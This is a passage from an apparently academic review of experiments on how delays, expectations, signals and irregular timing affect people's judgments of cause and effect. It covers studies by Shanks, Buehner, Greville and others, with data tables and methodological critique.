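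Attribution shift would produce this pattern. Suppose people credit only 60% of the late flashes to the button and the rest to the background. Success rates of 0.75 and 0.50 then look like 0.45 and 0.30, and the difference shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15. But any process that reduces both ratings by the same proportion, such as people learning less from late flashes, would shrink the difference equally. Greville and Buehner also point out that, with no delay, the students clicked more often on the poorer button than on the better one, and that the extra clicks could have caused the interaction.

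The students also chose between imaginary sums of money, such as £5,000 now or £10,000 in ten years. People differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards, and Greville and Buehner wondered whether those who discount them more steeply also do so for causes with delayed outcomes. They found no correlation between the two tendencies in this group or in a second group of 71. Impatience for a reward does not seem to explain why a delay weakens the judged link between an action and a flash.

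The second group also had to pick which of three buttons was lighting a triangle. People whose ratings stayed higher under delay picked the right button more often (a correlation of 0.36), which Greville and Buehner take as a sign that some people are generally more resistant to delay. This is hard to establish with their measure, the area under each person's curve of ratings against delay, because someone who rates everything highly has a large area even if delay affects her as much as anyone else. Someone who paid close attention and correctly gave the prompt button a high rating would also score well on both tasks.

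### Younger and older adults

If people gave low ratings to a key with delayed flashes only because they could not match flashes to presses, a delay should lower ratings little in a task with marked trials. Mutter, DeCaro and Plumlee (2009), in *The role of contingency and contiguity in young and older adults*, used marked trials to compare 48 people aged about 20 with 48 people aged about 70. On each trial, a triangle appeared above a row of small boxes that emptied one by one to show how much time remained. The participant could press the space bar once or not at all. Any flash came one second later for half the participants and four seconds later for the others, and then the screen went blank before the next trial.

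In one problem the triangle flashed on 87.5% of trials with a press and 12.5% of trials without one, a ΔP of 0.75. Every flash fell inside a marked trial that contained at most one press, so participants didn't have to work out which press went with which flash. Even so, both age groups rated the key lower when the flash came after four seconds than after one. This counts against the idea that delays lower ratings only because people have to sort out a continuous stream of events. People could still have counted some late flashes as spontaneous, however, because Mutter and colleagues had shown them beforehand that the triangle sometimes flashed without a press.

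The effect of delay depended on age in another problem, where the probabilities were reversed, so pressing the bar prevented the flash. Participants rated each key on a scale from −100 (always prevents) to 100 (always causes). Younger people recognized the prevention more clearly with a one-second delay than with a four-second delay. Older people recognized it no better with the shorter delay, and another twelve older people did no better with a delay of only a twentieth of a second.

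Mutter and colleagues suggest that older people have more trouble learning that pressing prevents a flash because they are less able to call to mind events that did not happen. To learn this relation, a person must connect each flash with the press she did not make, and a shorter delay cannot help her think of that missing press. When an action produces an outcome, the experiment gives no sign that delay weakens older people's judgments more than younger people's.

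### Filling the gap

In animal experiments, a light or tone between an action and a late reward often restores much of the behavior that the delay had reduced. Shanks tested whether a tone would have a similar effect on human judgments, using the sixteen students who judged the space bar at probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. They judged the bar with no pause, with a silent two-second pause after each press, and with a steady tone that filled the pause. They rated it much lower with the silent pause than with no pause, and significantly higher with the tone than with the silent pause.

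Shanks concluded that the tone could abolish the effect of the delay. But he reported no test comparing the tone condition with the prompt one, so the experiment shows that the tone helped, not that it removed the effect entirely. He also argued that the tone did not work by changing how much people pressed, because the computer counted about as many presses with the tone as with silence. But the computer ignored presses made during the pause. If people pressed again during the silence but not during the tone, those extra presses, which never worked, would have made the bar seem less effective in the silent condition without appearing in the count.

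Reed filled the gap with a row of Xs on the screen. According to Buehner, the Xs appeared only after presses that would produce a flash, and they improved ratings considerably even though the instructions never mentioned them. In Reed's 2023 paper, volunteers again rated a bar with a three-second delay higher when a signal accompanied the delay.

That paper also included a less direct test. The screen showed a blue-green circle during one delay condition and a black circle during the comparison condition. Volunteers then saw circles of other hues between green and blue. When the triangle came promptly in the comparison condition and late without a signal in the delay condition, ratings were lowest for the original hue and rose for hues further from it, as though people had learned that pressing did little when that color was present. This pattern disappeared when the late triangle came with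 a signal. When the comparison condition had no triangle at all, ratings were highest for the hue that went with the unsignaled delay. The same bar with a delayed outcome could therefore seem a poor cause or a good one, depending on what people compared it with.

A signal can also weaken the link people learn between an action and its outcome. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a flash of light just before the outcome should have this effect on a key press. Alcalá, Kirkden and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, expected a signal to weaken the link when the delay was short and strengthen it when the delay was long. Their participants defended a city from alien mushrooms by firing a weapon with the space bar. Every shot caused an explosion in some conditions, and two thirds of shots did in others. The signal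 was a half-second change in the color of the sky. About eighty students took part in each of three experiments, and their average ratings on the 100-point scale were as follows.

| Experiment | Delay of the explosion | Rating without a signal | Rating with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 65.6 | 65.3 (1.5 seconds after the shot) |
| 1 | 6 seconds | 44.9 | 56.6 (1.5 seconds after the shot) |
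| 2 | 6 seconds | 31.0 | 48.1 (right after the shot) |
| 2 | 6 seconds | 31.0 | 36.7 (just before the explosion) |
| 3 | 2 seconds | 66.1 | 68.5 (gray sky, just before the explosion) |
| 3 | 2 seconds | 66.1 | 65.1 (white sky, just before the explosion) |

In the first experiment, causal ratings without a signal were about 21 points lower at a six-second delay than at a two-second delay. The signal raised ratings by about 12 points at six seconds but had no significant effect at two. In the second experiment, the signal helped when it came right after the shot, but its effect just before the explosion was not statistically significant. Competition appeared only in how often people fired, which fell with the signal at two seconds while the ratings did not change. Ratings for the same six-second delay without a signal were 44.9 in one experiment and 31.0 in the next, so only comparisons within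 an experiment are reliable.

### Bridging the delay or removing it

Buehner doubts that a signaled delay counts as a delay. When Reed's Xs appeared, participants knew that the press had worked before the triangle lit up, so they could fill in the contingency table from the Xs alone. On this reading, the signal experiments give people immediate feedback in another form, so they do not show that people can overcome a delay.

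Alternatively, the signal may be a middle event that links the action to the outcome, much like the intermediate causes that Hume thought people look for. Shanks mentions two versions of this idea from animal research. The tone might become associated with both the press and the flash, or it might strengthen the direct association between them.

The second experiment by Alcalá and colleagues supports the feedback explanation. A half-second signal at either end of a six-second delay leaves a gap of about five and a half seconds, so if the signal merely bridged the delay, it should help about equally in both positions. Only the early signal, which gave prompt feedback about the shot, helped reliably. Reed likewise found in 1999 that a signal's value depended on how soon it followed the press. The cover story may have contributed, because the instructions said that a flash in the sky meant that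 the participant's weapon, or a comrade's, was shooting. A participant who believed this could credit herself with the shot as soon as the sky changed, provided she took the weapon to be her own.

Feedback about success does not explain Shanks's result so easily. As he describes the procedure, a pause followed every press, and the tone filled the pause whether or not a flash was going to follow. Students could learn from the tone that the computer had registered the press, but not that the press had worked. But any flash that a press produced came as the tone ended, so a student could count a flash at that moment as a success for pressing and the absence of one as a failure. The tone would then have helped her in the same way as marked trials do, without removing the delay or building an association across it.

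To tell these accounts apart, an experimenter could give some people a signal after every press and others a signal only after successful presses, with the same delay and timing in both groups. If the signal helps by telling people promptly that a press succeeded, only the second group should benefit. If it helps mainly by marking when the outcome is due, both groups should benefit.

### Weaker evidence and prompt computers

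Giving a lower rating to a button whose effect comes late can be reasonable, because in a free-operant task a delay also weakens the evidence. Greville and Buehner's triangle lit up by itself once in every ten seconds. The chance that it would do so within a quarter of a second after any given click was about one in forty, so the button had almost certainly caused a light that came on that quickly. Within five seconds of a click, the chance was nearly one in two. A student who did not know how long the button took to work therefore had good reason to take a late light as weaker evidence that the button worked.

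Students rated only how effective the button was, so a student who thought it probably worked well but might not work at all could only choose a number in between. An average rating that falls with delay could therefore mean that people think the cause is weak, or that they are less sure it is a cause.

Msetfi and colleagues warn of a gap between the programmed contingency and the one people experience, and a delay also widens that gap. If a two-minute session ends before the last flashes arrive, the presses in its final seconds appear to fail. With presses spread evenly over the session, a sixteen-second delay would reduce a success rate of 0.75 to 0.65. A four-second delay would reduce it only to about 0.73, and Shanks and Dickinson recorded 0.72 for their raters. This error is too small to explain the drop in ratings at four seconds, but it grows with the delay.

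Participants also had reason to expect the space bar to work immediately. Before the first problem, Shanks and Dickinson asked everyone to press it and see what happened. The triangle lit up at once, and participants could press the bar a few more times with the same result. Then the triangle flashed four times by itself. When a flash later came four seconds after a press, participants could easily assume that the triangle had again flashed by itself.

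Shanks and Dickinson gave two reasons to doubt that raters simply took "causes" to mean "causes immediately". First, raters also give a key lower ratings when the triangle often flashes without it, even if the key works promptly. Second, the players who earned points also stopped favoring the slow key, though nobody asked them about causes. The second reason is a good answer to the claim that raters merely misread the question. It does not rule out that the players looked for a flash right after each press, as the demonstration had taught them to, and thought the key had not caused the later flashes.

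## Experiments that change what people expect about the delay

The raters in Shanks and Dickinson's experiment had already seen the space bar light the triangle at once, so they had reason to expect no delay. To test how much such an expectation matters, an experimenter can give one group a reason to expect a delay, give another group no such reason, and show both groups the same events. The knowledge mediation hypothesis predicts that people who expect a delay will rate the cause of a late outcome higher than people who don't.

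### Children, marbles and a bell

Mendelson and Shultz published an early experiment of this kind in 1976, which Buehner describes in his thesis. They used two wooden boxes. The upper box had two holes in its top, A and B, and the lower box held a bell. Children aged four and a half to seven and a half watched the experimenter drop marbles into the holes. Every child saw each of three sequences twice.

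| Marbles dropped | What happened |
|---|---|
| One in A, then one in B five seconds later | The bell rang right after the marble in B |
| One in B only | Nothing |
| One in A only | The bell rang five seconds later |

The counts clearly favored A as the cause, and only closeness in time favored B. The bell rang on all four occasions with a marble in A and on neither of the two without one, a ΔP of 1. It rang on two of the four occasions with a marble in B and on both occasions without one, a ΔP of −0.5.

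Some of the children saw a rubber tube between the boxes, as though marbles could roll down it to the bell. These children mostly credited A, while those who saw no tube mostly credited B. The time a marble needs to roll down the tube can explain why the first group preferred A. The route alone cannot if the tube served both holes, because both marbles then had a way to reach the bell. Buehner complains that Mendelson and Shultz are vague about how they arranged the tube. He also objects that the experimenter really rang the bell with a hidden foot switch, while the children had to choose between A and B, so a child who suspected a third cause could not say so.

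In Siegler and Liebert's study with the bulb, the computer and the cards, children had no reason to expect a delay. They first watched the computer apparently light the bulb eight times in eighty seconds. The experimenter then inserted cards, and the bulb lit either at once or five seconds later. When it lit late, children were less likely to say that the card had lit it, both for the individual flash and "overall". Whether the bulb lit after every card or after half of them made no reliable difference overall, though eight- and nine-year-olds began to take it into account towards the end. Buehner thinks the demonstration biased the children towards the computer, because they already knew that it could light the bulb and never saw the cards work without it.

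In a 1999 experiment, also described by Buehner, Schlottmann showed children why an outcome was late. Her "mystery box" had two holes in the top and room for one of two toys inside. In the fast toy, a ball tipped a seesaw that struck a bell at once. In the slow toy, the ball rolled down a runway and reached the bell a few seconds later. Children aged five to ten and adults explored both toys. All the age groups could then predict how long each toy would take and tell from the timing of a ring which toy was in the box.

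The experimenter next put the slow toy in the box without showing which hole it was under. She dropped a ball into one hole, waited, and dropped another into the second hole just before the bell rang. The first ball must have rung the bell, because the second could not have travelled along the runway so quickly. Older children and adults chose the first ball, but five- and seven-year-olds chose the second.

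The younger children had the relevant knowledge, since they had just used it to predict and explain single rings. They failed when they had to use it to reject an event that came immediately before the outcome. Buehner suggests that they could not yet combine what they knew about the toy with what they had just seen. Knowing the delay matters more for single-case attribution when there are two candidate causes, because with only one ball, a child who ignored the delay could still give the right answer.

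Buehner points out that these results don't transfer directly to the triangle experiments. Schlottmann's toys never failed, and the experimenter taught the children about them in conversation. In the triangle experiments, the space bar worked on three presses out of four, and participants had to work out its effect alone. A choice between two balls also can't show a gradual fall in how strong a cause seems.

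### Telling people that the key may be slow

Buehner therefore repeated the triangle experiment with adults and changed what half of them expected. All fifty people whose data he analyzed first saw the bar light the triangle immediately. Half then read that the bar would sometimes light it only "after a certain delay", and produced five flashes that came four seconds late. Everyone then judged a bar that worked immediately and a bar with a four-second delay, each followed by a replay like the one Shanks and Dickinson used.

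Both groups rated the working bar above the replay, even with the delay. The delay lowered ratings of the working bar by an average of 34 points out of 100. Buehner's test statistics imply a drop of about 48 points without the warning and about 20 with it, so the warning reduced the drop by roughly three fifths.

Part of that benefit could have come from how people pressed. After a successful press, the computer ignored further presses until the flash had ended. Someone who pressed every three seconds would waste one press after each success. Each press that counted had a 75% chance of working, so she would need about 1.33 of them per success. Adding the wasted press makes 2.33 presses per success, so 43% of her presses would work. If she pressed every five seconds, she would waste none, and 75% would work. People who expected a delay pressed less often, and about 62% of their presses on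 the slow bar worked, compared with about 41% for the others. The warning therefore changed the evidence people saw as well as how they interpreted it.

Ratings closely followed the success rate each person had experienced. On the line Buehner fitted to relate the two, a bar that worked on half the presses would be rated about 56 if prompt and 45 if slow. Among people who had seen a success rate of at least 57% with both bars, delay made no significant difference. But this group was small and had selected itself by pressing slowly, so the comparison is weak evidence that delay itself does not lower ratings. Shanks and Dickinson's raters had seen a 72% success rate with a four-second delay and still rated the slow bar lower than the prompt one.

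Buehner then repeated the experiment with 47 people and let every press count, including those made while a flash was on its way. Success rates now stayed near 75% at both delays, and the warning no longer changed how often people pressed. The test statistics imply that the delay still lowered causal judgments only about two fifths as much among people with the warning as among people without it, much as before. Since both groups had seen equally good evidence, the warning must have changed how people interpreted it.

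Buehner reports that the loss in the group with the warning was no longer statistically significant, though only narrowly, with a test statistic of 2.01 against a threshold of about 2.02. Buehner and May (2003), in *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, likewise conclude from two experiments that expectations alter the effect of delay and that the usual free-operant task confounds delay with weaker evidence. In their 2009 paper, Buehner and May make a stronger claim, summarizing their studies from 2002 to 2004 as showing that delays of up to four seconds did not impair the judgments of people who knew a delay was possible. In the thesis experiments, however, a smaller loss remained.

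The new procedure also made some flashes seem spontaneous. When someone pressed three times in quick succession and then waited, up to three flashes followed four seconds later, with no press between them. In the four groups that judged the slow bar, between 18% and 37% of the flashes came with no press since the previous flash. Anyone who took these flashes to be spontaneous would have rated the bar lower, even if they knew about the delay, and this may explain some of the remaining loss.

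### The words or the practice

People who got the warning had read about a delay, but they had also produced five late flashes themselves. Buehner concedes that this practice may have caused some of the effect. An associative theory could then explain part of the result without assuming that people knew anything about mechanisms, if it allowed them to learn the length of an interval from experience.

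Recent experience affected ratings in the first of the two experiments. People who judged the prompt bar first gave the slow bar much lower ratings than people who began with the slow one. Among the thirteen people who had the warning and began with the slow bar, the slow bar averaged 75 and the prompt bar 88. Buehner treats this difference as evidence that the harm from delay can disappear, because it was not significant and his test had a 94% chance of detecting a 30-point loss. But the same test could easily miss a real loss of 13 points. In the second experiment, the order of the two bars did not significantly affect ratings.

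He also mentions an unpublished 2001 study with York Hagmayer in which people learned from earlier examples how long a delay to expect. People who had seen late outcomes judged that the cause produced the effect in a new sequence with late outcomes. People who had seen prompt outcomes judged that the cause prevented the effect in the same sequence, or that the two were unrelated. Attribution shift predicts the preventive judgment. A few earlier examples apparently changed the direction of the judgment as well as its strength.

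### A light switch and a grenade launcher

In daily life, people seldom get a warning that a cause may be slow. They infer it from what they know about how something works. To test whether this knowledge also helps, Buehner gave people a button on a screen and one of two stories about it. In one story, the button was a light switch connected to a bulb. In the other, it fired grenades into a distant training range. In both stories, other people might also cause the outcome.

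He used his online questionnaire about expected delays to help choose the stories. The elevator was unsuitable because it stays where it arrives until someone calls it away, so a participant could not observe the effect repeatedly. For the grenade, 38 people who answered a revised version of the questionnaire gave a median estimate of eight seconds, but their answers varied widely. Of the 35 answers he sorted into categories, 15 were over ten seconds and nine were five seconds or less.

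In each experiment, the button produced the outcome on 75% of clicks, and nothing else produced it in the conditions below. Buehner also tested a two-second delay in the first two experiments, but the effect of the stories is clearest at five seconds.

| Experiment | Light bulb, at once | Light bulb, 5 seconds late | Grenade, at once | Grenade, 5 seconds late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 students, each judging both stories | 80.0 | 50.2 | 81.6 | 52.4 |
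| 124 volunteers, each judging one story at one delay | 55.8 | 17.8 | 73.1 | 47.6 |
| 160 volunteers, each judging one story at one delay, new rating scale | 74.1 | 38.9 | 74.7 | 51.2 |

When the same students judged both versions, the story made no difference, and the delay lowered ratings by about 30 points in each. Buehner suspects that the students noticed that the two problems were the same apart from the pictures, and that the ten conditions taught them about the program instead of about lights or grenades. When each person judged only one combination, the delay lowered ratings less for the grenade than for the light bulb, by about 26 points against 38 in the second experiment and 24 against 35 in the third. The grenade story thus removed about a third of the loss, compared with about three fifths for the explicit warning and practice.

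The evidence for this smaller benefit is not strong. In the second experiment, four people denied that the switch had any effect on a light that came on at once. Their answers lowered the rating for the prompt light, so the drop in the bulb's rating with a delay looked smaller than it might have been. The test of whether the delay affected the two stories differently was not significant in that experiment and fell just short of significance in the third. In the third experiment, however, people rated the late explosion significantly higher than the late light.

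The averages in the first two experiments also hide a split in the ratings. With a five-second delay, many people rated the grenade launcher close to 0 and many others close to 100, so the average of about 50 described hardly anyone. Buehner attributes the split to the question he asked. Participants first said whether clicking had any effect. Those who said it did then read that nobody else was causing explosions and estimated how many would follow 100 clicks. He meant them to imagine that nobody else was causing explosions, but some may have taken it as fact and credited themselves with every explosion they had seen. When he replaced the question with a scale from 0 ("no influence") through 50 ("moderately causes") to 100 ("strongly causes"), most ratings of the delayed grenade fell between 30 and 80.

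The split may have reflected more than wording. A yes-or-no question separates people who have found a relation from people who have not, and a delay could make some people miss it while others judge it correctly. On the rating scale, the same uncertainty can appear as a middling number. We can't tell from either format alone whether a delay makes everyone think the cause is a little weaker or makes some people miss it.

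Explosions might also be more noticeable than a light coming on, which could make them easier to remember after a pause. Buehner and May (2002), in *Knowledge mediates the timeframe of covariation assessment in human causal induction*, report that their third experiment ruled out this explanation. The loss also shrank further when the instructions stated how long the cause would take to work. A story leaves people to work out the delay for themselves, and the questionnaire shows how much their answers differ.

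### Outcomes that come too soon

The stronger form of the knowledge mediation hypothesis also predicts that people who expect a delay will doubt a cause whose outcome comes early. Buehner chose the grenade because a shell cannot hit a target miles away the moment it is fired. Yet his participants rated a launcher whose grenades exploded at once as highly as a light switch that worked at once, at about 75 in the third experiment. The results were consistent only with the weaker form, in which knowing about a delay makes people more tolerant of it.

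He gives several possible reasons. The participants all knew that a computer controlled the explosions and could show one at any time. Most students use light switches every day and have never fired a grenade, so they may have changed their minds more readily about the launcher than about the switch. They also had good evidence that the button worked, since an explosion followed three out of four clicks, so it would have been a mistake to reject the button because real grenades take longer.

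The spread of answers in the questionnaire suggests another reason. In Gong's model, an early outcome counts heavily against a cause only when a person has a precise idea of the delay. People who think that a grenade takes anything from two to twenty seconds don't, and their expectations are closer to a gradual decline than to a narrow peak. The late explosions also did not come at the expected time, because most people in the questionnaire expected to wait longer than five seconds.

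Buehner concluded that a fair test would need a real mechanism like Schlottmann's, in which a delay is physically necessary. *Temporal delays can facilitate causal attribution* (Buehner and McGregor, 2006) reports two experiments with a physical apparatus. Longer delays improved causal learning throughout, the reverse of the usual pattern. Buehner and McGregor (2009) explain in *Contingency and Contiguity Trade-Offs in Causal Induction* that the apparatus looked as though it should work slowly. Participants consistently rated the relation as strongly causal when the delay was long, but sometimes judged it not causal at all when the delay was short.

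This is the best evidence for the stronger form in adults' ratings, because people who merely tolerated delays would have rated the prompt and delayed causes equally. It also shows that the more prompt of two otherwise identical causes does not always seem stronger. Buehner and McGregor propose that people associate a typical timeframe with each kind of device, and that this can prevent them from learning that a particular device works at a different speed. A preference for prompt outcomes would then be a special case, found with light switches and keyboards because people expect those to work at once.

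If that is right, knowledge of a mechanism can mislead as well as help. Someone who is sure but wrong about how long a cause takes to act may reject a real causal relation that someone with no expectation would have accepted. The usual result with a slow space bar and the low ratings for a fast cause that looks slow would both be examples.

### Learning the delay from marked episodes

In all these experiments, the experimenter or the look of the device suggested how long the cause should take. People can also learn from the outcomes themselves that timing matters. Buehner tested this with a scenario that was new to everyone. Twenty-four students watched a rocket on a foreign planet and tried to find out whether aliens popping out of a crater made it launch. In each twelve-second episode, a big alien or a small one appeared after two or nine seconds, or neither appeared. A three-second countdown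 followed, during which the student predicted whether the rocket would launch, and then it either did or did not.

One alien always led to a launch when it appeared late, but only three times in ten when it appeared early. For the other alien, these rates were reversed. The aliens' roles varied between students. After fifty episodes, students saw each alien again at each time and estimated how many of 100 such episodes would end in a launch.

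| | Appeared early | Appeared late |
|---|---|---|
| Alien that worked better late: actual launches | 30% | 100% |
| Average estimate | 47 | 76 |
| Alien that worked better early: actual launches | 30% late, 100% early | |
| Average estimate | 72 | 50 |

The students learned both patterns about equally well. Their estimates were less extreme than the true rates but moved in the right direction for each alien, and neither early nor late appearances had an overall advantage. Someone who assumed that a cause closer to its outcome must be stronger would have learned the first alien's pattern but not the second's.

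The intervals were also long by the standards of the triangle experiments. Including the countdown, late aliens appeared about six seconds before the launch and early ones about thirteen. In the usual free-operant task, a delay of four seconds is enough to lower ratings sharply. But the students had an easier task than someone pressing a space bar, because they didn't have to decide which alien went with which launch. Each episode had a clear beginning and end and at most one alien, and the students were told that only events within an episode could affect its launch.

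Buehner acknowledges that the students may not have been reasoning about causes at all. They could have learned that "small alien, early" is the kind of episode that ends in a launch, much as people learn to sort mushrooms by color and shape. Neither size nor timing was enough by itself, so students had to combine the two, but they could do so without believing that aliens launch rockets. The final question asked only for a forecast. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn from marked episodes how timing predicts an outcome, but not how the students would have judged the aliens as causes.

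In a 2003 study, Allan and colleagues adapted the bulb and grenade design to marked trials. The trial boundaries told participants whether the cause and the outcome had occurred together, so they only had to decide whether a delay of that length fitted the story. Buehner and McGregor raise the related objection that this has little in common with discovering a cause in a stream of events. But marked trials, which Mutter and colleagues also used, are useful for showing whether a delay still matters once people know which events belong together.

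A 2007 study by Greville and Buehner, summarized by Buehner and McGregor, found that timing affected causal judgments even when people didn't have to match causes with effects or remember anything. Participants saw tables of individual cases that showed whether the effect occurred in each case and, if so, on which of five days. They judged the cause to be stronger when the effects clustered soon after it than when they came late in the five days, although ΔP over the whole period was the same. When ΔP was zero, they judged that the cause produced the effect if the effects came early and prevented it if they came late.

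These judgments need not be mistakes. Buehner and McGregor give the example of a terminally ill patient with three months to live who dies immediately after an ill-judged intervention. People hold the intervention responsible because it made him die sooner, even though he would have died within three months anyway. Similarly, a headache pill is worth taking even if the headache would have gone away by itself in the evening. ΔP over a fixed period does not capture such differences, but people can notice them by comparing when things happened. Timing can therefore still matter when people know which cause goes with which effect.

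### Changing beliefs about the other causes

A delay can also weaken causal judgments less when people learn something about the rival causes and nothing new about the delay. Buehner and May investigated this in 2009 with a film of a tank driving across a training range. Participants watched the tank roll over disks on the ground and judged whether the disks made it explode. The explosions came immediately or after two or five seconds. The film joined short clips without visible breaks, so the experimenters controlled what everyone saw, but participants had to decide which explosion belonged with which disk. Because participants only watched, a delay could not change how often they acted, as it had in the triangle experiments.

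Delays made people attribute the explosions less to the disks and more to the background. As attribution shift predicts, seeing the background do nothing beforehand reduced this effect, while watching more late explosions did not. The inactive background gave people less reason to suspect the unseen bombers, but no information about how long a disk took to set off an explosion.

A warning about the delay can help people recognize a slow cause by giving them a reason to connect a late outcome with the action. An inactive background can help by removing another explanation for the outcome. More examples of the same ambiguous sequence do neither. The students with the rocket did learn from examples, but they already knew from the episodes which events to compare.

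## Experiments with irregular delays or several possible causes

In most of the experiments so far, when an outcome was delayed, the delay was the same every time and no other possible cause was visible. Outside the laboratory, delays often vary and there are often several possible causes, and each of these makes it harder to tell what caused an outcome. For example, an infection can make one person ill after two days and another after five, and in the meantime both have eaten many meals and met many people.

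### Regular and irregular delays

Greville describes two drivers who flash their headlamps at red traffic lights, hoping to make them change. For one driver, the lights change about ten seconds after every flash. For the other, they sometimes change quickly and sometimes take much longer. The first driver decides that flashing works, and the second decides that the lights follow a fixed program. Both sets of lights would have changed eventually, so the drivers can judge whether flashing works only from the timing of the changes.

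A regular delay is informative because unrelated events rarely follow an action at the same interval each time. If a triangle lights up at random, once every ten seconds on average, the chance that it does so during one particular half-second, say around four seconds after a press, is about 5%. The chance that it does so after three presses in a row is about one in 8,500. By contrast, the chance that it lights up at some point in the four seconds after a press is 33%, and the chance that it does so after three presses in a row is about one in 28. A person who notices that the light always comes after the same delay therefore has much better evidence that the press causes it than one who notices only that it always comes fairly soon.

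The simplest associative account predicts that irregular delays should make a cause seem stronger than constant delays with the same average. A pairing of cause and outcome adds less associative strength as the delay grows, and research on animals suggests that this strength falls fastest over the shortest delays. If a pairing adds 0.50 units after one second, 0.33 after two and 0.25 after three, two outcomes that each take two seconds add about 0.67 in total. One outcome that takes one second and another that takes three add 0.75, although the average delay is the same. Pigeons behaved as this account predicts in a 1976 experiment by Cicerone. They pecked more at a key that delivered food after varying delays than at one with a constant delay, and this preference grew as the delays became more varied.

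People seem to have the reverse preference. *Temporal predictability facilitates causal learning* (Greville and Buehner, 2010) reported three experiments in which students clicked a button and judged its effect on a triangle. Each click had a 75% chance of lighting the triangle, and the computer set the delay separately for each light.

In one of these experiments, 31 students judged eighteen versions of the button for ninety seconds each. The delay averaged two or four seconds and was either constant or varied within a four-second range. Students rated how much the button controlled the triangle, giving an average of 53 out of 100 when the delay was constant and 47 when it varied. The length of the delay had a larger effect than its regularity, with a partial eta-squared of about 41% compared with 10%.

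Another sixty students judged buttons with average delays of three or six seconds. They also judged buttons that had no effect, for which the computer replayed flashes that earlier students had produced. Ratings of the working buttons averaged 57 when the delay was constant, 49 when it varied within a three-second range and 46 when it varied within a six-second range.

People might need longer to learn an irregular relation, since studies of motor skills have found that varied practice slows learning at first but leads to better performance later. Greville and Buehner therefore let 33 students work with each button for either two or four minutes. The extra time did not significantly change the ratings, and students still rated the irregular buttons lower than the regular ones.

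Regularity also helps less when the action often fails. In another experiment in his thesis, Greville gave 23 students buttons that worked on 80%, 50% or 20% of clicks, after a delay of either exactly two seconds or anywhere from zero to four. Students rated the regular button significantly higher than the irregular one only at 80%. This makes sense if people have to experience the interval many times before they notice that it is constant.

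In another experiment in the thesis, 40 other students judged buttons in a task where every button worked and the triangle never lit up by itself. The effect of regularity was not significant. When the delay averaged three seconds, ratings stayed at about 66 however much the delay varied. When it averaged six seconds, ratings fell from 61 for a constant delay to 49 for the most irregular one. Greville suspects that the task was too easy, because anyone who stopped clicking for a while would have seen that the triangle never lit up by itself and would not have needed the timing.

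### Watching instead of pressing

A person who presses a button can click three times quickly, pause, and see whether three flashes follow with the same spacing. Someone who only watches must wait for such a pattern to occur. Greville and Buehner (2015), in *Temporal predictability enhances judgements of causality in elemental causal induction*, tested whether regular delays help watchers too. Participants watched a triangle while a pointing finger on the screen pressed the button. The finger repeated an earlier student's clicks in one experiment and pressed at random in another. In the last two experiments, students first pressed the button themselves and later watched a replay, without knowing the clicks were theirs.

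The triangle also lit up spontaneously about once every ten seconds in the experiments marked "with spontaneous flashes". Average ratings out of 100 were as follows.

| Task | Average delay | Constant delay | Delay varies within 3 seconds | Delay varies within 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching an earlier student's clicks (33 students) | 3 seconds | 54.6 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| | 6 seconds | 54.5 | 45.7 | 37.6 |
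| Watching random presses, with spontaneous flashes (32 students) | 3 seconds | 52.8 | 44.8 | 41.0 |
| | 6 seconds | 40.2 | 35.7 | 31.7 |
| Pressing (25 students) | 3 seconds | 65.2 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| | 6 seconds | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.1 |
| Watching a replay (same 25) | 3 seconds | 60.2 | 53.0 | 46.1 |
| | 6 seconds | 58.2 | 50.8 | 48.8 |
| Pressing, with spontaneous flashes (29 students) | 3 seconds | 57.5 | not tested | 55.7 |
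| | 6 seconds | 56.2 | not tested | 42.0 |
| Watching a replay, with spontaneous flashes (same 29) | 3 seconds | 58.1 | not tested | 48.0 |
| | 6 seconds | 48.4 | not tested | 46.5 |

The constant delay has the highest rating in every row, though its margin over the most irregular delay ranges from 2 to 23 points. In the last experiment, the overall effect of regularity narrowly missed significance. Greville and Buehner think that spontaneous flashes weaken the effect, because a regular cause looks irregular when one of these flashes comes between a click and the flash it caused. Pressing and watching led to similar ratings overall.

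These results count against the simple associative account, which predicts higher ratings for irregular causes in every row. Greville notes that an associative theory in which people also learn the intervals between events could explain them. Attribution shift can explain them too. Someone who repeatedly sees the same long delay may lengthen the window within which she credits outcomes to the action, and a constant delay then always falls within that window.

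### Is a long delay a problem in itself?

If irregular delays lower ratings, long delays might lower them only because long delays usually vary more than short ones. Greville reports that Krynski made this argument in 2006. As in Gong's model, long delays spread the chance of an outcome over more time, so an outcome at any one moment is weaker evidence for the cause.

Suppose a cause always works, and its delays follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a quarter of the average. The probability density at the expected moment is about 0.80 per second if the average delay is two seconds, and about 0.40 if it is four. If other causes produce 0.05 outcomes per second, an outcome that arrives exactly when expected favors the cause over the others by 16 to 1 for the faster cause and 8 to 1 for the slower one. The slower cause would also reach 16 to 1 if its delays had the same standard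 deviation as the faster one's. On this view, short delays have an advantage only because they vary less.

Two of the experiments in the table fit this view well. When the delay was constant and the triangle never lit up by itself, participants who watched rated the three-second and six-second buttons 54.6 and 54.5, and students who pressed the buttons rated them 65.2 and 66.0. Greville and Buehner conclude that uncertainty may cause the lower ratings usually attributed to delay. When the triangle sometimes lit up by itself, the longer delay lowered ratings again.

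But the absence of spontaneous flashes can't be the whole explanation. The forty students in Greville's easy task saw none either, yet they rated the six-second buttons significantly lower than the three-second ones. The original space-bar experiments also had none, and longer constant delays lowered ratings there too.

Krynski's argument can still be correct despite these results if the variability that matters is in how long the delay seems. In 2005 Young, Rogers and Beckmann pointed out that people remember long intervals less accurately than short ones. A constant delay of six seconds may seem like five on one occasion and seven on the next. But this makes the argument hard to test, because an experimenter who keeps the delay constant cannot make people perceive it as constant.

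### Events that come between cause and outcome

A longer delay also leaves more time for something else to happen. In 2010 David Lagnado and Maarten Speekenbrink tried to separate the effect of these intervening events from that of the delay itself, using a task with three possible causes. According to Greville and Buehner's summary, each bacterium appeared on the screen for two seconds and could have feelers, spots or a tail, one of which made stomach cramps more likely. A flash of the screen represented the cramps.

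In the first experiment, the delay before the cramps had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 1 second. People rated the true cause higher when the delays varied less, so regularity can help even when there are several possible causes. The second experiment varied the length of the delay and the chance that another event would occur during it. Intervening events lowered the ratings more than the length of the delay did, which supports the interference explanation over memory decay, at least for delays of this kind.

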